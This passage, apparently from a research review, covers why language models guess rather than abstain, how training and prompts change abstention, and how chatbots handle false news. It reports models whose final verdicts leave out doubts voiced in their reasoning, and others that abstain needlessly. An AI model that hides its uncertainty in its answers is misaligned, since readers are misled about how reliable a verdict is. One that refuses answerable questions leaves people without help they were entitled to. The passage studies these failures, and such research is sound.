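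Wan and colleagues also suggest that reasoning makes models easier to mislead. They base this on Qwen-turbo, the only model they class as a reasoning model. But its rating for the subtlest claims (4.05) is almost identical to that of the much older GPT-3.5 (4.07), which was not trained to reason at length.

LiveFact wouldn't show any of this, because its headlines come from real coverage. A model that treats whatever it reads as true could do well on LiveFact but badly when searching for a rumour that several unreliable sites have copied from each other.

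### Why guessing pays

Developers choose training methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks reward guessing, because "I don't know" earns nothing, just like a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right:

- If only correct answers count, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0.
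- If a wrong answer also costs a point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and abstaining still earns 0.

More generally, if a wrong answer costs $L$ points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points make guessing worthwhile only above 50%, 75% and 90% confidence, respectively. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little.

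Two OpenAI reasoning models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. For the second pair of rows, the prompt included the instructions that only correct answers count and that the models should make their best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
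| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. The last row also shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it gave about 6 more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so it would have been right on only about a tenth of the questions it had left unanswered.

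Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, so that a model can adjust. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of one point, all four scored higher when the prompt stated the penalty than when it didn't. But they did not adjust enough to penalties of three and nine points, where all four had negative scores and would have done better by always abstaining.

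The experiment shows that current benchmarks favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models under different scoring, so it remains unclear whether doing so would reduce guessing. They also acknowledge that people asking real questions rarely say how serious an error would be for them.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations for hallucination alongside the scoring argument. One is that tuning rewards the answers people like, and people like to be agreed with. The other is a mathematical result from 2024 that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain. This is compatible with the 2024 result, which counts any output that differs from the correct answer as a failure. That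 would include "I don't know", while OpenAI's claim is only about false statements.

Fact-checking benchmarks differ in whether they give a model credit for saying it does not know. The PolitiFact test by DeVerna and colleagues gave no credit for "not enough information", and Singh and colleagues allowed only "true" or "false". LiveFact gives full credit for a correct "ambiguous", so a model does best by choosing the label most likely to be right. When a model sees only the earliest evidence, answering "ambiguous" nearly always earns credit. A model that gives a more definite answer at that stage loses points, perhaps because earlier training rewarded definite answers.

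### Reasoning training and abstention

As part of a larger study of 20 models, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared model versions from successive stages of training, which can show how rewards change a model. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others concern events after the model's training or leave out a detail needed to answer. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

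The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each reply counted as an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. For example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

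To separate the stages of training, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on the Llama 3.1 base model:

1. Training on example responses improved abstention for most kinds of question.
2. Training on pairs of better and worse responses generally improved it further.
3. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and precise instructions, made it worse.

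The last step fits the argument about guessing, because its reward depends on getting a definite answer right. But the first two steps are evidence against the idea that tuning always makes models less humble. Little in a base model's training leads it to write "I don't know", and examples can teach it to.

In one important exception, abstention dropped sharply at the first stage when a question came with a passage that lacked a necessary detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples contained few such cases. Of their results, this one should carry over best to fact-checking, where a model often has to notice that headlines are about the right story but don't show whether the claim is true.

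LiveFact offers some support. Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base were more accurate than Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct before the headline, and less accurate after it. But two pairs of models from one family are weak evidence, and the figures for the 8B base model are uncertain.

Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 Distill and s1.1, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, the kind their training had focused on, and they often invented the missing detail and carried on. Raising s1.1's thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of effort were mixed.

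The chains of thought often included doubts that the final answer left out. People who use a reasoning model to check news can miss this useful information if they read only the verdict.

A system prompt describing when to abstain was enough to repair part of the damage. It raised abstention in both standard and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues regard this as a patch that doesn't improve the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty. It's hard to be sure, since a model that abstains correctly when asked must have some way of telling which questions to abstain on. LiveFact's prompt already gives models part of this help by listing "ambiguous" as a possible answer.

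These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and reasoning training doesn't have to cause this loss. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, against 3% for o4-mini, so OpenAI evidently changed something in its training between the two. Nobody seems to have compared reasoning models with their predecessors on claims and evidence in the same controlled way. R1 Distill would be a good place to start, because its predecessor, Llama 3.3 70B, already overcommits on most of LiveFact's unsettled claims.

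### What happens inside the model

A model whose chain of thought contains doubts that its answer omits may have detected the problem without acting on it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. It studies ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets.

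They began with the moment before the model writes its first word. Some first tokens lead to replies such as "I don't know" or "The context is insufficient", and the rest lead to an answer. The *commit-abstain margin* is the score of the highest-scoring answering token minus that of the highest-scoring abstaining one:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{commit}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and the sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin also helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, the margin was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

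The margin is approximately the sum of contributions from the model's attention heads, which move information between words, and its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each of these components and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. They labelled components commitment-promoting if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if their gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open. These two groups form the circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

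Components that promote commitment to an answer tended to come earlier in the network. When the model eventually abstained, the margin still leaned towards answering until about 80% of the way through the network, then fell sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models commit to answers without support because the signal to abstain arrives late and is often too weak.

They tested this by removing or amplifying components. Moderately amplifying the components that promote abstention cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Amplifying the components that promote committing to an answer had the opposite effect. When the researchers multiplied the signals by ten or more, the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but the abstention-promoting ones still left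 many unsupported answers.

This shows that the components affect the decision. The explanation that a late correction is too weak is less certain. Removing the abstention-promoting components hardly changed how well the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions, so they seem to make abstention more likely in general and do little to detect missing information. Removing the commitment-promoting components made the separation much worse, and also made the models more likely to answer. Much of the information about whether a question is answerable therefore seems to lie in how strongly those components promote answering. The models were also about as likely to abstain needlessly as to answer without support, so strengthening the abstention-promoting components would reduce unsupported answers only by adding needless abstentions.

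Two of the three datasets resemble fact-checking. SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue has questions that need several documents, one of which is removed. Pavlíček and colleagues similarly withheld evidence from their judges. The separation was best on MuSiQue with a Qwen model (91%) and worst on SQuAD 2.0 with a small Llama model (64%). When a model judges a claim, however, the prompt offers "undecided" as a label, so choosing it doesn't depart from the expected kind of answer. The same components might handle both tasks, but Nguyen and colleagues tested only questions. They also tested only tuned models, so their results don't show which stage of training produced the circuit.

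They also trained a small classifier to read the circuit's contributions and decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin alone, so the components contain information that is lost when the model adds them up. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If about half the questions were answerable, as those figures imply, unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to 24%.

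## How can a fact-checking system be made to abstain at the right times?

When a system should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do. The rule for when guessing raises the expected score on a benchmark applies here too, except that the person running the system chooses the penalty. If a correct verdict gains 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and an abstention scores 0, the system should give a verdict only when its chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call this cut-off Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to classify. It is 0% for $c = 0$, 50% for $c = 1$ and 75% for $c = 3$. A reporter looking for leads might accept a low $c$, because someone will check each lead anyway, but the operators of a website that prints "false" beside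 people's posts would want a high one.

The table applies this scoring to the four judges that Pavlíček and colleagues tested on 300 AVeriTeC claims.

| Judge | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 153 | 50 | 153 | 103 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 118 | 28 | 118 | 90 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 121 | 38 | 121 | 83 | 7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 57 | 22 | 57 | 35 | −9 |
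| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious 27B Qwen judge scores higher than the 9B one once $c$ exceeds about 1.6. At $c = 3$, the 9B judge is barely better than no judge, and Nemotron is worse than no judge. These scores give no credit for a correct "not enough information" verdict. Counting each of those as a point lowers the threshold to about 1.4.

A judge can outscore another at a high $c$ just by deciding less often. To test whether the 27B judge also chooses well which claims to decide, we can imagine discarding the 9B judge's verdicts at random until 146 remain, the number the 27B judge gave. About 110 would be right and 36 wrong, compared with 118 and 28 for the 27B judge. The larger model may be somewhat better at choosing, but a difference of eight verdicts could easily be chance.

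### Ranking verdicts by confidence

If a system attaches a confidence figure to each verdict, its operator can set a threshold and withhold any verdict that falls below it. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, define it as two functions, one that picks the label and one that decides whether to release it. They measure it by coverage, the share of verdicts released, and *selective risk*, the share of released verdicts that are wrong.

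Here is an invented system that gives five verdicts with confidences of 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The third and fifth are wrong.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong verdicts released | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 90% | 40% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 80% | 60% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 70% | 80% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 60% | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*, and the area under it summarizes the result in one number, where lower is better. If the confidence figures were meaningless, the curve would on average be flat at 40%, and raising the threshold would remove the same share of right and wrong verdicts. Changing the threshold only moves a system along its curve, so a method has to lower the curve to improve discernment.

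Abstaining on uncertain cases can fail to reduce one kind of error even when it reduces another. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares programs that detect invented references in academic papers. Language models wrongly flagged fewer genuine references when they abstained on the entries they were least sure about. The false-alarm rate of a conventional tool, bibtex-updater, hardly changed (5.1% on all entries, 5.6% on those where it gave a verdict).

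Abdaljalil and colleagues' system splits a claim or question into conditions and uses a small entailment model to compare each condition with the evidence. They report that abstention sharply reduces error, but some of their own results contradict this. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe, withholding the least confident fifth of the answers slightly raised the error rate for all six language models they tried. With GPT-4o mini, it rose from 51.5% to 56.0%.

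The confidence calculation may be the problem. It uses the condition with the clearest evidence, although a claim is only as certain as its weakest part. A claim that dockworkers went on strike to embarrass a minister would get high confidence because the strike is well documented, even if the motive is not. The results on scientific claims are uninformative too, because a version that ignored the evidence and always answered "not enough information" scored 100%, so every claim in that test must have had the same label.

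### Letting the model answer "uncertain"

A developer can also leave the decision to the model. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, gave GPT-5.4 a claim, a web search tool, two search tools for academic papers and a way to run code. After up to eight rounds, the model returned "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain", along with its confidence and the kind of source it had relied on. Yang compared this agent with three simpler uses of the same model, which had to decide on every claim. The percentages Yang reports correspond to these counts on 95 claims:

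| Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| Memory, with step-by-step reasoning | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| Web search | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent that may answer "uncertain" | 87 | 2 | 6 |

The agent was right on 97.8% of the claims it decided, which Yang presents as a useful trade of coverage for reliability. But plain web search decided every claim and made the same number of errors. By abstaining, the agent gave six fewer correct verdicts without reducing errors, so web search scores higher for any value of $c$. The agent scores higher than the model's memory alone only if the penalty for a wrong verdict is more than five times the reward for a right one.

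Five of the six verdicts the agent withheld relied on web pages, news or forums, but so did most of the verdicts it gave. This pattern is therefore little evidence for Yang's reading that the agent was sensibly cautious about weak sources. The claims were also too easy to be a good test of abstention, since GPT-5.4 could judge 97% of them from memory. An agent like this might do better on a set where more claims are unsettled.

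### Using doubt as a reason to search

An unsure system can look for more evidence before it abstains. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compute two signals from a claim before any search. *Certainty* is the difference between the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false" as its next word. To measure *consistency*, they ask the model to explain the claim first assuming it is true, then assuming it is false. An entailment model estimates how strongly the two sets of explanations contradict each other, and consistency is one minus that estimate.

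A model that knows Australia's capital will mention Canberra under both assumptions when it checks the claim that the capital is Sydney. A model that doesn't know may argue for whichever side it was given. The two signals determine what happens next:

| Certainty | Consistency | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answer from memory |
| High | Low | Search for evidence on the point where the explanations conflict most |
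| Low | High | Ask the model what it is missing, then search for that |
| Low | Low | Search repeatedly, reassessing the evidence each time |

The combined signal was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. With GPT-4o mini on HOVER, it cut the expected calibration error from 39 points to 21. With GPT-4o, the whole system had an F1 of 0.76 on HOVER's false claims. An earlier system that uses stated confidence to decide when to search had 0.66, and the best of the other systems compared had 0.68.

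Both signals can miss uncertainty. If the two most likely next words belong to the same verdict, the formula sets certainty to its maximum. A model that gave "True" 26%, "true" 25%, "False" 24% and "false" 23% would count as fully certain, although it was almost evenly split between the two verdicts. Vague explanations rarely contradict each other, so a model that hedges can look consistent. It's also unclear which kind of search suits the third row of the table. Wang and colleagues write that the repeated search worked better there on all three datasets, but in their results table the targeted search is ahead on two of them.

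This system is better at judging when to search, but it never abstains. It always returns "true" or "false", even for a claim that no search could settle. A developer could have it return "undecided" when both signals are still low after the repeated search, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

Confidence may also fail on the questions where a search would help most. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, asked models medical questions from a standard licensing exam and from a much harder specialist test. They measured confidence by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Five recent models, which rated their own confidence, scored as follows without retrieval:

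| Model | Standard exam, accuracy | Standard exam, AUROC | Specialist test, accuracy | Specialist test, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.87 | 57.5% | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.84 | 45.0% | 0.54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.82 | 31.0% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.54 | 41.0% | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.46 | 30.5% | 0.49 |

Three of the models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones on the standard exam, where they made few errors, but none could do this well on the specialist test. The main experiment used an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, and retrieval raised its accuracy on the specialist test from 14.8% to 26.0%. No confidence threshold did better than retrieving every time. The older model's failure is partly unavoidable, because random guessing among ten options is right 10% of the time, and nothing can predict which guesses will be lucky.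 Lucky guesses explain less of the failure in models that got 40% to 60% right.

Breaking news is an extreme case of the same problem. A system that checks breaking news should always search, and use its confidence measure only to decide what to do with the results.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence is popular because it works with any model, including those whose makers don't reveal token probabilities. Its main weakness is that it may indicate whether a model will commit to an answer better than whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models answer a question, then choose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. In nearly every combination of model and dataset, stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

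None of the signals predicted correctness well. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.56 for correctness, and its token probabilities reached 0.62. A threshold on stated confidence would therefore mostly reproduce the abstentions the model would have made anyway.

Asking the model to check its own answer in a separate step can work better. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this self-verification on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the model answered 80% of a set of school science questions, 27.1% of its answers were wrong if self-verification decided which to withhold, compared with 36.9% if the average probability of the answer's tokens did. Since coverage was the same, the lower error rate is a gain in discernment. The gain was smaller on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Self-verification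 lowered the error rate there from 44.4% to 39.5%, but adding up the tokens' log probabilities lowered it to 37.5%. TruthfulQA is closer to fake news than school science is, and a model that repeats a popular falsehood will probably also judge it correct when checking.

A prompt can at least make abstentions easier to examine. *I-CALM* (2026) uses a prompt that requires a model to give its best guess and a confidence figure even when it replies "I don't know". The operator of a fact-checking system could use these to count the needless abstentions and choose a different threshold for abstaining afterwards.

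### Rewards for right, wrong and withheld answers

Training can teach a model to prefer abstaining to giving a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes a group of replies to each question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. In a group with one wrong answer and one abstention, the abstention scores higher, so the model learns to abstain. If both scored −1, the model would learn nothing from that group. When a group also contains a correct answer, that answer scores highest, and the model learns to attempt the question.

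They compared the two scoring schemes on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained, abstentions scored as wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained, abstentions scored 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The last version gave about 4 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the version that almost never abstained, and 20 fewer wrong ones. It got 74% of the questions it answered right, compared with 60% for the other version. Random abstention would have left that figure at 60%, so the model had learned to abstain on questions it was more likely to get wrong.

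Wei and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which did much worse. They found the questions that a model failed in all of 256 attempts, changed the answers to "I don't know" and trained on the result. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5 7B trained this way answered 9.8% of questions right and 11.3% wrong, averaged over four datasets. The reward scheme produced nearly the same share of wrong answers, 12.9%, but almost twice as many right ones, 18.6%.

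These were open-ended questions, and the same reward would not work for claims that are simply true or false. *TIAR* (2026) points out that scoring 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer fixes the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. With only two possible verdicts, the more likely one always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so abstaining would never raise the expected score. A fact-checker trained this way needs a larger penalty for wrong verdicts, or an answer key that labels some claims "undecided", as LiveFact's does.

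Another way to raise the threshold is to change the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) makes this reward an adjustable setting, $r$, while right and wrong answers still score 1 and −1. Answering then has the higher expected reward only when $p > (1+r)/2$, so $r = 0.5$ has the same effect as requiring 75% confidence. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) varies the reward with the question. A system that searches for answers scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For abstaining, it scores one minus its estimated chance of success, before a further adjustment. That again puts the threshold at 50%.

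The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) is 1 for a right answer or an open admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. It sets no sensible threshold for abstaining, because a model could earn the maximum by never answering. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and lost less than 15% of its original accuracy. The paper argues that admitting doubt only where it is uncertain lets the model earn more while changing its behaviour as little as possible. If so, the balance between answering and abstaining comes from the limits on how far training may change the model, not from the reward.

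### When training teaches silence

Such balances can fail through what *KARL* (2026) describes as an "abstention trap". Early in training, a model given a fixed three-way reward produces mostly wrong answers and abstentions, so it learns to favor abstaining and stops attempting answers before it has found which questions it can answer. Che and colleagues show mathematically how this can happen even with questions the model already answers well.

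In one simulation, the model is right on 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, and it loses 4.5 points for each wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only above 82% accuracy, so the model should answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. At first it answers nearly everything and loses heavily on the hard questions. If a single tendency to answer governs both kinds of question, those losses also make the model less likely to answer the easy ones.

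Two forces might bring the answers back. One is the reward for answering easy questions. The other is a penalty that developers normally add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that both are multiplied by

$$s(1-s)$$

where $s$ is the probability of answering. At $s = 0.5$ this factor is 0.25, but at $s = 0.001$ it is about 0.001, so both forces almost vanish once the model has gone quiet. The average score meanwhile rises from well below zero towards zero, and a developer watching it would think that training was going well.

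They reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the collapse disappeared. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. Wei and colleagues avoided this outcome, perhaps because their penalty was only 1 and the retrieved pages made more questions answerable.

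A common way of normalising rewards, dividing each score by the spread of scores in its group, can also erase the chosen penalty. If only one reply in a group attempts an answer and the rest abstain, a wrong answer has the same effect on training whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. The model then behaves as if $c$ were 1.

Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every question during training and report a confidence figure $r$ with each answer. The report earns

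$$1 - (Y - r)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average, a model scores highest when $r$ equals its true chance of being right. It also needs a bonus for correct answers, because otherwise it could earn full marks by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence. The operator applies the threshold only after training, so a newsroom and a social network could use one model with different values of $c$.

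With this training, the smaller model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. This is the most promising of the training methods for discernment, because it targets the confidence figure and lets the operator set the rate of abstention. But Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component, tested only one family of models on short factual questions, and chose a mix of questions that would produce the collapse. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for verdicts on news.

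### Changing the threshold with one example

Very little training can change how readily a model abstains. Li and Gu (2026) point out in *AbstentionOPSD* that reasoning models often notice in their chain of thought that a fact is missing, then answer anyway. They trained a model on a single problem, which asks for the price of a long payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. A frozen copy of the same model served as the teacher. Its prompt included two extra sentences telling it to answer if the information given was enough and to abstain otherwise. Over ten updates, the model being trained learned to match the teacher's word probabilities without seeing those sentences.

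They tested Qwen3-4B on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science:

| Version | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| With the two sentences in the prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained on about 1,100 problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

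Training on the one problem produced about 158 more correct abstentions than the original model gave, and about 12 fewer correct answers. It changed how the model responded to missing information but did not improve the model's ability to detect it. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could tell answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after training (AUROC 0.957 and 0.955). When a missing fact came up in the chain of thought, the original model gave an unsupported answer 42.7% of the time, and the trained one 4.5%.

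So this method changes the threshold for abstaining without making the model better at telling when evidence is missing. The results still improve greatly because the original threshold was in the wrong place. Kirichenko and colleagues had also seen other reasoning models express doubts that didn't affect their answers. A developer whose model already detects missing evidence may need only this kind of correction. It can't help a model that mistakes a related headline for proof, because neither the student model nor the teacher model would detect a problem.

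The headline result also depends partly on the choice of example. When Li and Gu trained on six other unanswerable problems, one at a time, overall accuracy ranged from 66.7% to 83.9%, compared with 86.6% for the payphone problem. The two sentences in the prompt reached 81.9% with no training, so training on a typical single example would improve little, if at all, on using those sentences.

### Wording the undecided option

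Adding those two sentences is the easiest intervention in this section and one of the most effective. They raised correct abstentions by 28 points with almost no loss of correct answers. They define when to abstain, based on the information supplied, and tell the model to answer otherwise. A prompt that only urges caution would be more likely to raise both correct and incorrect abstentions.

A model may also abstain simply because the prompt offers a third option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment in which models choose between "True", "False" and "Unknown". Other versions of the prompt change only the third option, to "I don't know" or to an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". A model that chose "Cerulean" as often as "Unknown" would be using the third option to avoid a verdict, whatever the option was called.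 In a follow-up, the model must replace each "Unknown" with "True" or "False". If the claims were evenly split between true and false, accuracy near 50% on these forced answers would suggest that the model did not know, while much higher accuracy would mean that it had abstained on claims it could judge.

The same test would be informative on LiveFact claims that the model still called ambiguous three days after the headline, even though news reports had settled them by then. Before the event, a correct forced answer could just be a lucky guess.

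The definition also has to specify how a news checker should treat details that the evidence doesn't mention. Pavlíček and colleagues' prompt ruled out "supported" if a detail was missing from the evidence, while LiveFact's reviewers often took a missing detail as a sign of a fake. A model can't infer either standard from the word "undecided". A prompt could, for instance, instruct it to ignore a missing detail that wouldn't change a reader's conclusion, and to follow AVeriTeC's rule on when missing coverage counts against a claim.

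## What happens when the public relies on these verdicts?

A reader who asks a chatbot about a news story has no set of correct answers to check the reply against, and often no other source at hand. About 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). About half of the US adults who do so say they have seen information they believed was wrong, and a third have trouble telling true claims from false ones. In August 2026, two organisations published tests of how chatbots handle the false stories such readers ask about, and their results seem to conflict.

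### Two tests in August 2026

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that took the story for granted ("why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access. When they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

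*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which an answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the body and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the 180 answers met all three conditions, and only 12 never challenged the story. The other 30 or so were partly right and partly wrong.

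Search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results (15%), compared with 7% for the chatbots. The scoring was lenient for both. A page of results passed if at least one relevant link avoided repeating the falsehood, and a chatbot passed even if it told the false story, as long as it added a caveat near the end. A quarter of the search pages came from Yandex, a Russian engine, so the chatbots' lead over Google's ordinary links may be smaller than their overall lead. The AI summaries that some engines show above their links did worse than the links, though Google's were mostly right.

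From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wrote neutral questions about claims they were checking. They put the questions to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing each article, and again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors in the models' answers, 33 before publication and 6 after.

Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern pictures or videos. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model judged an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window to be real. Grok identified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Publication often led models to correct their answers, including every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture. But two Gemini models still classified a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a made-up quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor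 of New York, but then incorrectly stated that he was not the mayor.

### How both results can hold

Full Fact reports 39 errors but not the number of correct answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Its list leaves out every claim that all the models handled well, so dividing the errors by the number of entries would exaggerate how often the models fail.

The 33 earlier entries list 60 wrong answers by individual models. If all five models received every question, they got 60 of 165 answers wrong on the claims that were hardest for them. The error rate over all the claims could be close to NPR's.

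The age of the stories probably matters most. NewsGuard had already fact-checked each story in NPR's test, while Full Fact first asked its questions just before publishing its own article. Abu-Fadel cites work by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, so publication may not explain the whole difference, but Full Fact's second round of questions also suggests that publication matters.

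Pictures are a separate difficulty. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had sent links to social media posts instead of the image files, and had used the developer interface instead of the consumer product. A model that couldn't open the link may have been guessing from the question. Even then, it should have said it couldn't see the picture, and calling the picture real was overcommitment.

Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran that check after Full Fact contacted it, when models could already find Full Fact's articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three, also appears in seven of the 33 earlier entries.

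The wording of the questions explains little here. Full Fact asked neutral questions, while half of NPR's were worded as if the false claim were true, which should have made NPR's test harder.

Every story in NPR's test was false, so a chatbot that rejected every one would have had a perfect score. Full Fact found a few cases where chatbots rejected something true. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled genuine footage of a market fire as AI-generated, and Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had promised to keep prescriptions free in Wales.

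### When chatbots stopped declining to answer

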